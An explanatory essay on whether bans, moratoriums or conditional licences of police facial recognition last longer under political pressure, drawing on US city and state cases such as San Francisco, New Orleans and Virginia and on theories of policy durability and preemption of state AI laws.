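# Bans and Conditional Licensing for Contested AI Capabilities: Which Lasts Under Political Pressure

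## Bans, moratoriums and licences, and why facial recognition is the test case

A government that objects to a use of artificial intelligence can forbid it or allow it under conditions. American states and cities have tried both on police facial recognition, software that compares images of faces and estimates whether they show the same person. San Francisco barred its police from using it in 2019. By the end of 2021, about two dozen state and local governments had passed various restrictions, according to Insurance Journal's *U.S. Cities Are Backing Off Banning Facial Recognition as Crime Rises* (2022), a Reuters report. Some of those rules still stand, but lawmakers repealed or rewrote others or let them lapse, in several places while crime was rising and the police wanted the software back.

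That history bears on the wider question of which kind of rule lasts longer under political pressure, and which does more while it lasts. Among people who worry about frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, some want a pause on developing more capable models and others want a licensing regime. Either would have to survive years of pressure from companies, agencies and voters who want what it restricts. Facial recognition offers seven years of experience to learn from. *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026) notes that no overarching federal statute governs its use by state and local police. States and cities have therefore written their own rules, which differ enough to compare.

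### What happens when nobody acts

A ban forbids a technology or a use indefinitely, with no procedure for getting permission. A moratorium is a ban meant to last only until a set date, until a condition is met or until a later decision lifts it. Conditional licensing allows the use only under stated conditions, such as a permit, a warrant, a council vote or an accuracy test.

People in these fights often use "ban" and "moratorium" loosely, but some care a good deal about the difference. ABA Journal's *As facial recognition software becomes more ubiquitous* reports that when San Francisco was debating its rule, the president of a community group called Stop Crime SF said the group wanted a moratorium, and that banning the technology "forever" was stupid. The article also points out that the city can overturn its own law. An ordinary vote can therefore end a ban, even though the ban has no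 end date.

Lawyers can object to the distinction between bans and licences on the ground that a licence is itself a ban with exceptions. The statute that governs how US federal agencies act supports this view. Its definition of a licence, which Biber and Ruhl (2016) discuss, includes approvals, registrations and even statutory exemptions. In the longer version of their article, *The Permit Power Revisited*, they answer the legal scholar Richard Epstein, who had attacked the power of legislatures to prohibit an activity and then leave an agency free to authorize it. The law review site Jotwell summarizes their definition of a permit as administrative action that allows conduct the law would otherwise prohibit. By that definition, a driving licence is an exception to a ban on driving.

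Bans and licences differ in what happens when legislators and officials do nothing. Suppose a police department wants to use a new tool. Under a ban, the use stays unlawful unless the department gets the law changed. Under a licence that requires approval in advance, the department also can't use the tool by default, but it can force a decision by applying, and the licensing body can approve the use without a change in the law. After approval, the use continues until somebody withdraws the permission or the permit expires. Some licensing rules let the use begin immediately unless an official objects.

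San Francisco put a licensing scheme and a ban in the same chapter of its code. Under the San Francisco Board of Supervisors' *Administrative Code* (2019), a city department that wanted surveillance technology had to submit an impact report, have a public hearing before a technology committee and win a vote of the Board, the city's legislature. The same chapter made it unlawful for a department to obtain or use face recognition technology, or information from it, and offered no route to approval. In March 2024 a ballot measure, Proposition E, changed the procedure for the police. The current text from the San Francisco Board of Supervisors lets them start using a new surveillance tool, submit a policy within a year, and continue using the tool unless the Board passes an ordinance disapproving it. If the Board does nothing, the police can now keep using the tool, whereas under the 2019 text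 they could not have started. The face recognition ban remains, with some exceptions for features built into phones and other devices.

Moratoriums differ in the same way. California's 2019 rule against facial recognition on police body cameras had a sunset clause, a provision that ends a law on a set date unless the legislature renews it. Its co-sponsor, Phil Ting, told Governing that colleagues would not accept more than three years. The bid to renew it failed by two votes, and the use became lawful without conditions. Fidler and Hurwitz explain in *An Overview of Facial Recognition Technology Regulation in the United States* that Vermont's police may not use the technology, except in cases of child sexual exploitation, until the legislature approves it. The prohibition stands if the legislature never returns to the subject, so an opponent of the technology would much prefer Vermont's moratorium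 to California's.

### Lasting on paper and lasting in practice

Durability on paper is how long a rule stays in law without repeal, expiry or weakening amendment. Durability in practice is how long and how fully the conduct it targets stays within its limits. A rule can last on paper while failing in practice, and checking only whether it has been repealed can miss that failure. Austin, Texas, bars city employees from using facial recognition and, with certain exceptions, from using information that comes from it. While that rule was in force, Austin police made 13 recorded requests for police in neighbouring Leander, which had no such rule, to run faces for them. Some of the searches led to arrests, according to a Washington Post investigation summarized in Biometric Update's *Police in US cities that ban facial recognition asking others*.

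A simple measure of how well rules last on paper is the repeal rate, which is the number of repeals in a group of rules divided by the total years those rules have been in force. Dividing by years in force matters because newer rules have had less time to be repealed. In a hypothetical case, legislatures have repealed two of ten bans over a combined 50 years in force, and one of ten newer licensing laws over a combined 20 years. The bans look twice as fragile by share repealed, 20% against 10%, but their repeal rate is slightly lower, at 0.04 repeals per year in force against 0.05.

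The measure is biased, though, because it leaves out expiry and amendments. California's moratorium expired, so it does not count as a failure. Leaving out amendments probably makes licences look more durable than they are, since a legislature or an agency can loosen a condition without repealing anything. There are also only a couple of dozen rules to count, so one extra repeal can shift the result noticeably.

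### How a search works

Most police use of facial recognition is retrospective search, which compares a still image from an investigation with a database of photographs. The investigator starts with a picture of an unknown person, called the probe image, such as a frame from a shop's camera. The investigator can edit the image before submitting it, for instance to change the angle of the face, which can affect accuracy. The software turns the face into a set of measurements, sometimes called a faceprint, and scores its similarity to the faceprint of everyone in the database, which may hold mugshots or driving licence photographs.

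In an investigation, a facial recognition system usually returns a list of the highest-scoring images for a person to review, according to the *Guide to State and Local Laws on Facial Recognition Technology* (2025) from the Security Industry Association, the trade group for companies that sell such products. The reviewer decides whether any candidate resembles the probe and, if one does, passes on a name as a lead for detectives to check by other means. The score is the software's measure of how alike two images are, not the probability that the person committed the crime. A system set to return its closest faces will do so even when the right person is not in the database.

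In 2015, two undercover officers in Jacksonville, Florida, bought $50 worth of crack cocaine from a man they did not know, and one of them photographed him on an old phone. The police ran the grainy pictures through a facial recognition system that the Pinellas County sheriff operates for agencies across the state. It returned several possible matches, including Willie Allen Lynch, and the two officers then identified him as the seller. His lawyer learned of the search eight days before the trial. The courts did not make the state hand over the other possible matches, and Lynch was sentenced to eight years in prison, the ABA Journal reported.

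Conditional rules apply to different steps in this process. An accuracy standard covers the software. Colorado and Washington require a warrant or court order for specified uses. In 2019 Ohio's attorney general ordered continuing audits of the state's system and training for officers who use its database. Other rules limit what police may do with the result, for instance by barring arrests based on a match alone.

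Live facial recognition automatically compares faces in live camera feeds with a watchlist of wanted people. A retrospective search starts with one incident and one unknown person, while a live system scans everyone who walks past. In New Orleans, a private camera network sent officers a phone alert with a location when it detected someone on a wanted list, The Marshall Project (2025) reported. The technique has not always worked. In the first phase of a 2018 trial on a New York bridge, the system detected no faces within acceptable limits. Some governments treat live use more strictly because it scans so many people who are not suspected of anything. Seattle's 2016 police policy permitted facial recognition with regular audits, but never for real-time tracking. San Francisco's ban covers both live and retrospective use, since it defines facial recognition as any automated or semi-automated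 process that helps to identify or verify a person by their face.

### The wave of 2019 to 2021

San Francisco's supervisors voted eight to one for a ban on facial recognition in May 2019. It covered the police and the other city departments (Mehrotra, 2019, *San Francisco Bans Facial-Recognition Tools for Its Police and Other City Departments*). Oakland and Somerville, Massachusetts, followed within months. Catherine Crump, a law professor at Berkeley, told the ABA Journal that it was the first time she had seen communities halt the use of a surveillance technology. Communities had usually debated such a technology, then adopted it with promises of oversight.

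Research on errors in face-analysis software strengthened the movement. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested commercial software that guesses a person's gender from a photograph, and found error rates 8.1 to 20.6 percentage points higher for women than for men, and 11.8 to 19.2 points higher for darker faces than for lighter ones. Matching a face to a database is a different task, but the finding entered the debate about policing. The movement also gained strength from the protests after a police officer murdered George Floyd in 2020. Jackson, Mississippi, banned police use that year. According to The Markup's *Police Say They Can Use Facial Recognition, Despite Bans* (2021), Pittsburgh did too, and Portland, Oregon, extended its prohibition to private businesses open to the public. Minneapolis and King County, Washington, followed in 2021.

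New city bans nearly stopped after 2021. Biometric Update's *US cities weigh value of facial recognition for police* counted roughly 18 by the end of 2020, five more in 2021 and none in 2022 or 2023. That count omits Anchorage, Alaska, which voted ten to one for a near-total ban in 2023, as the same outlet had already reported in *The politics of facial recognition in the US still swings like pendulum*. Even so, one ban in two years is far below the pace of 2020. By the time bans slowed, federal tests had shown large gains in accuracy, vendors were lobbying harder and crime had become the main subject of local politics.

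Counts of these rules differ, mostly because they cover different things. The digital rights group EFF listed 17 local bans on government use about three years after San Francisco's vote. Fidler and Hurwitz counted at least 16 localities with rules specific to facial recognition in July 2022. The Security Industry Association's guide lists 13 states and 23 localities as of December 2025, but that includes laws that only set conditions. Five of EFF's 17 bans let police investigating a specific crime use results obtained by another body, and a stricter count might exclude those bans.

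Secrecy adds to the problem. Fight for the Future, a campaign group whose online map many people consult, told MeriTalk that an exhaustive list was nearly impossible and that it relied partly on reports from the public. Route Fifty's *Public outcry over facial recognition technology leads Milwaukee police to ban it* (2026) reports that the city's police gave up the technology "for now" after an outcry. It is unclear whether to count that decision, because it is a department's policy and not a law. These choices affect any repeal rate. With the same number of repeals and the same average age, a list of 17 rules gives a rate about a third higher than a list of 23.

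### Cities choose their own rules

A harder problem for any comparison is that these rules were not randomly assigned. Crump thought the bans reflected how communities felt about their police, civil liberties and public safety, and those same feelings help decide whether a ban survives. In West Lafayette, Indiana, where the mayor was a former police officer, proposals for a ban failed twice in six months. Detroit's police signed a facial recognition contract in 2017 without council approval, and the city kept the technology under a policy despite years of organizing against it. *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb* (2026) records the activist Tawana Petty's 2020 complaint to the council that Detroit was using on Black residents a technology "being banned in predominately white cities". Jackson, a mostly Black city, is an exception, but Petty was right that the cities with bans were not a cross-section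 of the country.

The circumstances in which bans passed could make them look either more or less durable than bans generally are. If they passed mainly in places with deep, long-standing distrust of the police, they will look durable largely because of that distrust. They will look fragile if they passed because of one summer's protests. There is some evidence for this second possibility in New Orleans, where organizers told Vice that their ordinance had to be "dragged across the finish line" and might already face attempts to reverse it.

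Comparisons within one place avoid part of this problem. San Francisco's voters loosened the approval process for police surveillance tools in 2024, and the face recognition ban in the same chapter remained, although this is only one case and the change concerned other tools. Virginia and New Orleans both replaced a ban with conditional rules in 2022, so the rule changed while the population and the police stayed roughly the same.

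## What it takes to undo a law

Political scientists, economists and lawyers have several explanations for why some laws survive pressure that undoes others. These explanations have different implications for bans and licences, and some of the implications conflict.

### Who has to agree

A veto player is a person or body who must agree before a law can change. Veto players include presidents and legislative chambers in some systems, and the parties in a governing coalition in others. In the political scientist George Tsebelis's theory of policy stability, large changes get harder as veto players become more numerous and their preferences move further apart. They also get harder when the members of each body agree closely among themselves, because a reformer then has fewer waverers to win over. These obstacles would protect whatever the law currently says, whether that is a ban, a licence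 or no rule at all.

City ordinances are usually the easiest laws to undo. A majority of the council can repeal what a majority passed, although in some cities the mayor can veto the repeal. Repealing a state statute takes both chambers of the legislature (Nebraska has only one) and either the governor's consent or enough votes to override a veto. California's legislature can't change a statute passed by voter initiative without the voters' approval, unless the initiative allows it, but in some other states legislators can repeal one by an ordinary vote. A government can leave a treaty on its own if the treaty has an exit clause, though changing the terms takes the agreement of the other parties. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, six months after President George W. Bush gave notice.

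A ban should therefore last about as long as other laws of the same type, whatever it forbids. A licensing law of that type should last just as long, but its conditions may weaken sooner. If the law lets an agency or a police chief set the accuracy threshold or the list of crimes that justify a search, that agency or chief can loosen them without asking the legislature.

Counting veto players is less useful in a crisis. If a rise in crime turns the council, the mayor and the governor against a rule at the same time, it hardly matters how many of them must agree to repeal it.

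### Supporters that a law creates

Policy feedback is the way a law creates supporters or opponents who later affect its survival. Béland, Campbell and Weaver describe a major expansion of research on this old idea over the past three decades. The standard American example is Medicare, the public health insurance programme for older people. According to Patashnik and Zelizer, President Lyndon Johnson was confident that older Americans would mobilize to protect their new benefits. Stuart Kasdin, interviewed by the Niskanen Center about his budgeting research, found that running a programme through the tax code or as an entitlement can help it survive.

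Regulation can work similarly. In *Reforms at Risk* (2008), Eric Patashnik followed American reforms in areas such as taxes, farm subsidies, airline regulation and emissions trading after they became law. He argues that the reforms that lasted broke up the network of interests behind the old policy and changed who had a stake in the new one.

A licence to use facial recognition could gain defenders over time. Once a police department has permission, detectives build the software into their routines, a vendor has a contract to renew and an auditor has a paying client. All of them would lose something if the city withdrew the permission. Under a ban, the police and vendors still want the technology used, and vendors can keep selling it to other cities. The ban's beneficiaries are residents who each gain a little privacy, and campaign groups that may have moved on to other issues. On this account,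 support for a licence should grow over time and support for a ban should shrink.

However, the same interests that help keep a licence in place may also weaken its conditions. A vendor with a contract wants the licensing system to continue, but it would also like cheaper audits and a longer list of permitted uses. Detectives who value the software would rather not wait for a warrant. But a vendor has a commercial reason to defend a condition that shuts out competitors, such as a demanding accuracy test that its own software passes.

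Feedback can also produce opponents. Patashnik's *Limiting Policy Backlash* argues that reformers can tame but not completely neutralize the coalitions that form against a new policy. His later book *Countermobilization* (reviewed in SoRelle 2025) charts the growing frequency of such backlash and explains it as resistance to changes that threaten the existing political equilibrium. A ban seems likely to provoke backlash if it takes a working tool away from a police department, and less likely to if the department never had the tool.

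### Why "none" is easier to hold than "some"

In *Arms and Influence* (1966), the economist Thomas Schelling used poison gas as an example of how enemies keep to limits that nobody can enforce. The armies fighting in Europe in the Second World War kept gas off the battlefield. To allow some gas, the two sides would have had to agree on how much, where and against whom, and they had no means of negotiating. Using no gas at all required no such negotiation, and each side would have recognized the first breach.

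For police software, the argument favours bans. If a city forbids all use, a clerk who finds an invoice or a reporter who finds a search log has found a violation. If the city allows searches for "serious" crimes, the reporter also has to find out what the crime was and what the officer knew at the time. Each new category of crime then looks like a small step from the last. A ban is likely to hold until somebody breaks it openly, and may then give way all at once, whereas a licence is likely to loosen gradually.

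Unlike Schelling's armies, which could see what the other side was doing, residents can't see a search on a detective's computer. Some bans also never drew a clean line between no use and some use, because they let police use the results of another body's search.

Louis Kaplow's *Rules versus Standards* (1992) makes a related distinction. A rule, such as a speed limit of 55 miles per hour, sets out what is prohibited before anyone acts. A standard, such as a law against driving at an excessive speed, leaves a judge or official to decide afterwards what counts as a violation. Rules generally take more work to write and less to apply, so they suit conduct that happens often and in similar forms. A complete ban is a rule that is also easy to write, since the drafter doesn't have to separate good uses from bad ones.

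A licence's conditions can be rules or standards. "No search without a court order" is close to a rule, while "searches must be proportionate" is a standard. Licences made of rules should hold up better than licences made of standards, and this difference could matter as much as the one between banning and licensing. Because a ban is simple, it also covers uses that many of its supporters would permit, such as identifying a missing child. Its opponents can campaign on the most sympathetic of those uses.

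### Victims with names

Schelling also noticed that people respond more to a person they can identify than to a statistic. In a 1968 essay, he observed that the public will send money for an operation to prolong one little girl's life, but will hardly react to news that, without a new tax, worsening hospitals will cause a few more preventable deaths.

The costs and benefits of a ban on facial recognition follow this pattern. An unsolved murder has a named victim, a grieving family and a detective who can tell reporters that the software might have found the killer, though usually nobody can show whether it would have. The people the ban protects include those the software would have wrongly matched, who never find out that it protected them. Reporters therefore have many stories to tell against the ban when crime rises, and none in its favour even if it works perfectly.

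When police are licensed to use face recognition, both supporters and critics can point to identifiable people. Police can cite an arrest that began with a match, and critics can cite someone like Willie Allen Lynch, whose case became known because officers in Jacksonville ran a search. Such cases may move public opinion either way, including towards a complete ban. Their effect depends largely on disclosure, because the public can't identify a person harmed by a secret search any more than it can identify a person protected by a ban.

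### Weakening a law without repealing it

Opponents can sometimes undo a law without repealing it. In *Privatizing Risk without Privatizing the Welfare State* (2004), a study of the American welfare state, Jacob Hacker distinguished four kinds of change. Which one to expect depends on how hard the law is to amend and how much discretion its administrators have. When amendment is easy and discretion is wide, politicians can revise or eliminate the law. When amendment is easy but discretion is narrow, new rules tend to accumulate on top of the old ones, which is called layering. When amendment is hard but discretion is wide, administrators can turn the law to different purposes, which is called conversion. When amendment is hard and discretion is narrow, the likely result is drift, in which the text stays the same while circumstances change. For example, a minimum wage that nobody raises buys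 less as prices rise. *Beyond Continuity* (2005), by Wolfgang Streeck and Kathleen Thelen, described similar gradual changes in the economic institutions of rich democracies.

In Hacker's scheme, a ban is mainly open to layering and drift, because it gives officials little discretion. A council can add exceptions one at a time (layering), or new technology can fall outside the ban's wording (drift). A ban that names faces, for example, would not cover software that tracks people by their clothes or the way they walk. Licences are more open to conversion. A review committee can come to approve every application, and an audit can become a form that nobody reads, all without a vote to amend the law. Police can also evade either kind of rule.

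Flexibility may also help a law survive. *The Lifespan of Written Constitutions*, a study of constitutional change in every independent state since 1789, theorizes that ambitious executives, often acting in a crisis, are the greatest danger to a constitution, and that an adaptable text can placate them. By analogy, a police chief who can get emergency approval for a search has less reason to demand repeal. Licensing rules might therefore stay on the books longer because they are flexible, but how much protection remains depends on how flexible they are.

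### When a higher government steps in

Preemption occurs when a higher government overrides a lower one's rule. It gets around local veto players, as it did in the North Texas city of Denton in 2015. In November 2014, nearly 59% of Denton's voters had backed a ban on fracking, which breaks apart shale to extract oil and gas, even though the industry far outspent the ban's supporters, the Texas Tribune (2015) reported. Within hours of the vote, the state's land office and its largest petroleum association had sued, arguing that the city had intruded on state agencies' powers, according to a timeline from ACOEL, an association of environmental lawyers. Christi Craddick, who chaired the state's oil and gas regulator, said she would keep issuing permits in Denton because "that's my job", Hart Energy reported.

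The legislature acted before a court ruled on the lawsuits. House Bill 40 passed the House 125 to 20 and the Senate 24 to 7, according to Ballotpedia's *Texas House Bill 40 (2015)*. The governor signed it on May 18, 2015. Four days later Denton announced that it could no longer enforce its ban, and the council repealed the ban on June 17.

The statute left more room for conditional rules than for bans. According to an analysis held by the Texas Legislative Reference Library, a local rule could survive only if it regulated just above-ground activity, was "commercially reasonable", did not effectively prohibit drilling by a prudent operator, and did not conflict with other state or federal law. The state code, in FindLaw's *Texas Natural Resources Code*, presumes that a rule is reasonable if it has been in force for at least five years and drilling has continued under it. Denton said it would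 keep applying its existing drilling ordinance to surface activity.

However, the surviving conditions had to be mild. The Texas bill defines a commercially reasonable condition as one that lets a prudent operator "fully, effectively, and economically exploit" the oil and gas. Hart Energy reported that Texas mayors and other city officials had warned that the bill could undo drilling ordinances in 300 cities, most of which had no ban. A ban in one city, such as Denton's, can therefore provoke a state into weakening the conditional rules of other cities.

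Attempts to override state AI laws suggest that moderate rules can attract preemption as well as bans like Denton's. Many of the laws at issue require disclosure, testing or audits and prohibit very little. In 2025 Republicans in Congress tried to put a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation into President Trump's tax bill. A compromise would have cut it to five years and exempted some state laws, but the deal collapsed and the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium, according to the legal blog Inside Privacy. Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump’s Tax Bill* (2025) described the measure as the top priority of large technology companies, including Microsoft and Meta.

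That November, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (Quinlan, 2025) reported that Republicans were circulating similar language again. The administration then tried to act without Congress. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes a December 2025 executive order that set up a Justice Department task force solely to challenge state AI laws and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. In July 2026, the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement under which federal regulation would override conflicting parts of laws like Colorado's AI Act. The privacy group EPIC contends that neither the president nor the commission has the power to preempt state law.

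These efforts have had mixed results so far. States were increasingly regulating AI six months after the executive order, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations, but some states are forging* (2026). But in May 2026 Colorado replaced its 2024 act with a notice-based law, before any court had ruled on lawsuits from the Justice Department and Elon Musk's xAI. EPIC said the rewrite removed many important safety and testing requirements. The lawsuits may not have caused the change, but the sequence suggests that a threat of preemption can help loosen a conditional law without a court or Congress overriding it.

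Congress has meanwhile moved towards narrower proposals. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) covered a June draft from the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan. Their FRONTIER Act would bar new state obligations on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, but let states regulate those who deploy and use AI. The bar would probably not cover a city's rule about its own police. On November 19, 2026, Trahan proposed "floor preemption", which would override state laws weaker than the federal one and let stronger laws stand. As of late November, Broadband Breakfast reported, no preemption measure had become law, and Democrats were due to take over the House in January.

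Whether a strict state rule survives depends more on whether federal law sets a floor or a ceiling than on whether the rule is a ban or a licence. A federal ceiling overrides any stricter state rule. Under a floor, both bans and licences can survive, though someone will have to decide whether a given licence protects people more than the federal rule does. That decision should be easier for a complete ban.

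### What studies of repeal have found

*After Enactment* (2010), by Christopher Berry, Barry Burden and William Howell, traced the spending of every US federal domestic programme established between 1971 and 2003 and found that, contrary to an old belief, government programmes do die. Shifts in the parties' strength in Congress strongly influenced how long programmes lasted and how large they were, and a programme's survival depended partly on whether the coalition that created it still held power. Programmes need money every year, though, which gives opponents a regular opportunity to cut them, while a ban needs little or no money to stay in force.

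Amendment is closer to what happens to licences. In *Change, Continuity, and the Evolution of the Law*, Maltzman and Shipan (2008) studied how long significant acts of Congress lasted before a later law changed them. Acts passed by diverse coalitions were less durable than those passed by strong, unified ones. Acts were also more likely to be amended if they passed under divided government or when the House and Senate were ideologically further apart. A research summary on Grantome, a grants database, also reports that laws passed under divided government were amended sooner.

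These findings are compatible with the theory of veto players, even though divided government adds veto players. The theory is about conditions when someone tries to change a law, while the findings are about conditions when the law was written. A law that had to satisfy many parties probably contains compromises that some of them want to reopen. By this reasoning, San Francisco's ban, which passed almost unanimously, started with a better chance of lasting than a licensing law built on concessions to police, vendors and privacy groups. However, city councils differ a good deal from Congress, so the findings may not apply to them.

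State referendums are a better test of whether passing a measure has a lasting effect on the law, because measures that barely passed and measures that barely failed probably faced similar publics. Among measures since 1900 that came within 2.5 percentage points of the threshold, just under 80% of the policies that passed were in force a century later, compared with just under 40% of those that failed, many of which passed at a later attempt.

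The referendum data best fit the explanation that people stop thinking about an issue once the vote is over. They show no sign that policies build their own support over time, which counts against the feedback argument for licences. Winning made less lasting difference when a measure had drawn more news coverage, directly affected more people, or concerned taxes, which legislators can adjust by degrees. Police surveillance draws plenty of coverage, and a licence has many conditions to adjust, so neither a ban nor a licence is assured of lasting a century.

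The age of a rule also matters. Among US federal agencies created between 1946 and 1997, the risk of termination did not simply fall with age. One explanation is that politicians wait to see how an agency performs before deciding whether to end it. If city councils behave similarly, comparing new and old rules using a repeal rate that treats all years in force alike can be misleading.

### Where the predictions conflict

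If clear lines matter most, bans should outlast licences under the same pressure and restrain the police more tightly while they last. Bans should be repealed first if organized interests and named victims matter more. If victims are what drive repeals, repeals should cluster where crime was rising, whereas repeals driven by lobbying should follow campaigns by police and vendors. A repeal in a city where crime was flat would count against the victims explanation but not the lobbying one.

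By Schelling's reasoning, once a ban has one exception, there is no obvious place to stop, so the permitted uses should keep widening. If the conditions that replace the ban stay fixed instead, passing a ban first may be a good way to get a durable licence.

Policy feedback suggests that licences will survive in name while their conditions weaken, but visible harm could instead lead a council to withdraw permission after a scandal. If the referendum record is a guide, a ban or licence that drops out of the news should be hard to overturn until a crime or scandal draws attention to it again.

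## Repeal during a rise in crime: New Orleans and Virginia

New Orleans and Virginia both banned police facial recognition after journalists found that officers had been using it without the public's knowledge. Both allowed it again under conditions in July 2022, when the New Orleans ban was about 19 months old and Virginia's was exactly a year old. Killings were rising at the time, but that explains the repeal in New Orleans better than the one in Virginia.

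### How New Orleans came to ban it

For years, New Orleans officials said the police did not use facial recognition. In early November 2020, the city was still replying to a records request from the ACLU of Louisiana, a civil liberties group, that "The Police Department does not employ facial recognition software." This was technically true because the department had no software of its own, but detectives could ask the state police or the FBI to run a picture through theirs. The local news site The Lens revealed the practice that month, and the ACLU of Louisiana then obtained nearly 50 pages of emailed requests going back to 2018 (ACLU of Louisiana, 2020). The police superintendent, Shaun Ferguson, told the city council he'd had "no idea we even had access to this".

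The council passed its ban in December by six votes to one. Councilman Jason Williams and a local group called Eye on Surveillance had drafted a much more ambitious ordinance, according to The Lens' *New Orleans City Council bans facial recognition, predictive policing* (2020). Their draft would have created approval procedures, oversight and regular reports for every part of the city's surveillance system. The council removed this licensing scheme, along with a ban on licence plate readers. It kept four outright bans, which covered facial recognition, software that predicts crime, devices that imitate a phone mast to intercept calls, and software that tracks people or vehicles by traits such as clothing or colour.

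City officials could no longer obtain or use facial recognition, or information derived from it, but they could still use evidence from a search that no city official had run, requested or known about. Eugene Green, the council member who later led the repeal, argued that the ban had never been total, because investigators could use such information "if it was dropped into their lap".

The ban's supporters did not agree on how long they wanted it. Ferguson and some council members asked to postpone the vote while the police wrote a policy. Williams and another member, Helena Moreno, answered that the city should, if anything, ban the technology for now, until it had a comprehensive policy or the software became more reliable and less biased. Marvin Arnold, an organizer with Eye on Surveillance, thought the quality of the software was not the main issue. The ordinance had no end date, but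 at least some members who voted for it had already described when they might lift it.

### The repeal in New Orleans

In May 2022, Insurance Journal reported that homicides in New Orleans were 67% higher over the previous two years than over the two years before that. The increase had probably begun before the council passed the ban, since the later period started in 2020, although a later Insurance Journal report described crime as low when the ban passed. By the middle of 2022, the city had recorded 145 killings in six months, which put it on pace for its highest count since the late 1990s.

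Ferguson asked the council to repeal the ban, with support from Mayor LaToya Cantrell and several civic groups, including the NOLA Coalition. Ten national organizations urged the council to strengthen the ban instead, because faulty matches could lead to wrongful arrests. Despite its title, the *NOLA Coalition Letter Supporting FRT Ban* (2022), published by EPIC, came from opponents of repeal, not from the civic group of that name. The letter objected that an early version of the repeal would let police use any type of surveillance technology to identify suspects in a wide range of crimes. Citing recent malware attacks on the city, it also argued that the only sure way to prevent a leak of biometric data was not to use systems that collect it.

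On July 21, 2022, the council passed an ordinance from Green, Freddie King and Oliver Thomas by four votes to two. The Lens later gave the result as five to two, but only six of the seven members could have voted because Moreno was away with COVID. The ordinance let city police ask the Louisiana State Police to run a facial recognition search when investigating any of 39 listed crimes, including murder, rape and stalking. WGNO, a local television station, reported that an amendment from Joseph Giarrusso limited use to trained officers and added protections against treating a match as probable cause for an arrest.

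The repeal was partial. The council also gave the police back the phone-intercepting devices, but it kept the bans on predictive software and on tracking people by their characteristics. Those two bans lasted through the same killings and rise in crime, under the same mayor and council.

Cantrell called facial recognition a "force multiplying tool" in a statement from the City of New Orleans. According to the ACLU of Louisiana, both the police and the ordinance's sponsors had admitted that they had no evidence the technology would reduce violence. The police used it 13 times in the nine months from October 2022 and made no arrests as a result, according to Verite News' *NOPD use of facial recognition leads to zero arrests in nine months* (2023). The council had acted on the police's view of what they needed without asking them to show that the tool worked.

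### A judge or a police supervisor

New Orleans police do not need a judge's approval to run a facial recognition search, although the city council twice came close to requiring it. Reports on the rules disagree about who must approve a search, and Insurance Journal's *New Orleans Mayor OKs Facial Recognition Use for Cops* wrongly says that a judge must.

At the July meeting, council members JP Morrell and Lesli Harris proposed an amendment that would have required a judge to approve each search. They also wanted to keep police from using the technology to investigate abortions or consensual sex. The Supreme Court had overturned *Roe v. Wade* the month before, and abortion had become a crime in Louisiana. The amendment failed on a tie, with Moreno absent. Her vote would probably have carried it, since she sponsored a similar proposal two weeks later. It would not have saved the ban, because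 four of the seven members had voted to lift it.

That later proposal came before the council on August 4. This time the criminal court judges objected, saying that nobody had explained to them how the technology worked or how the police would use it. The sponsors removed the requirement hours before the meeting, according to Governing's *New Orleans City Council Regulates Facial Recognition*, and the rest of the ordinance passed six to nothing. It excluded searches related to abortion and consensual sex and required quarterly reports. The Lens' *Council passes ‘guardrails’ ordinance on police use of facial recognition* (2022) adds that the ordinance only urged the court to agree to receive information about searches.

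The ordinance New Orleans adopted in August 2022 did not require judicial approval, although the official record can give the impression that it did. New Orleans City Council's *Completed Agenda* (2022) describes the ordinance as "requiring judicial approval", but this refers to the proposal before its sponsors removed the judges' role. The agenda then records that the council adopted it "as amended". Under the New Orleans Police Department's *Use of Facial Recognition for Criminal Investigations* (2022), which took effect that October, a police supervisor, not a judge, approves each search. The request form also serves as a sworn statement that the police have exhausted all other reasonable ways to identify the person, unless the case is urgent.

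So the council replaced the ban with a rule that lets the police approve their own use of the technology, but only for listed crimes and with a duty to report. Green and Thomas proposed wider use in 2025, during a dispute over live alerts from Project NOLA, a private camera network. Thomas withdrew the ordinance that August, Axios reported.

### Virginia's one-year ban

Virginia's ban also began with a newspaper investigation. The Virginian-Pilot found that some gang detectives in Norfolk were using facial recognition, and Lashrecse Aird, a Democratic member of the House of Delegates, wrote House Bill 2031 in response, according to Campus Safety Magazine's *Virginia Lawmakers Ban Police Use of Facial Recognition* (2021). Her original bill would have let a police department use the technology if its local government agreed, but the Senate changed the bill to require the state legislature's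 approval instead. As in New Orleans, lawmakers turned a procedure for granting permission into a prohibition. The director of the Virginia Sheriffs' Association complained in Security Magazine's *Virginia's bill to ban facial recognition technology* that the bill now "freezes" police use, whereas earlier versions had given communities a choice.

The House accepted the governor's amendment by 99 votes to one and the Senate accepted it without dissent, Government Technology reported. The law, the Virginia General Assembly's *Facial recognition technology; authorization of use by local law-enforcement agencies* (2021), said that no local or campus police agency could "purchase or deploy" the technology unless a statute that mentioned facial recognition expressly authorized it. Departments that already used the technology had to stop on July 1, 2021. The law exempted commercial airports and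 did not cover the Virginia State Police, so the state's largest investigative agencies could keep using it.

People disagreed from the start about whether this was a ban or a moratorium. The Tenth Amendment Center (2021), which campaigns for states to resist federal power, called it a moratorium that would last until the legislature passed a law governing use. The legislature could have passed such a law even without the clause about authorization, but the 2021 law also listed what the authorizing statute would have to contain. Each department would need exclusive control of its system, and anyone who wanted the data in it would need a warrant. In *Virginia to Ban Local Police from Using Facial Recognition* (2021), EPIC interpreted the exclusive control requirement as ruling out Clearview AI, a company that matches faces against pictures it has collected from social media. These requirements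 could not bind a later legislature, but they suggest that the drafters expected one to return to the subject.

Whether Virginia's law was a ban or a moratorium affects how to count the case. If it was a ban, the legislature repealed it after a year. If it was a moratorium, the legislature did roughly what the text provided for, though sooner than supporters wanted and on terms they had not chosen. In daily effect it was a ban, because police departments had no way to apply for permission while it was in force. Still, anyone who cites Virginia as proof that bans are fragile should mention that the law's text left room for the legislature to permit use later.

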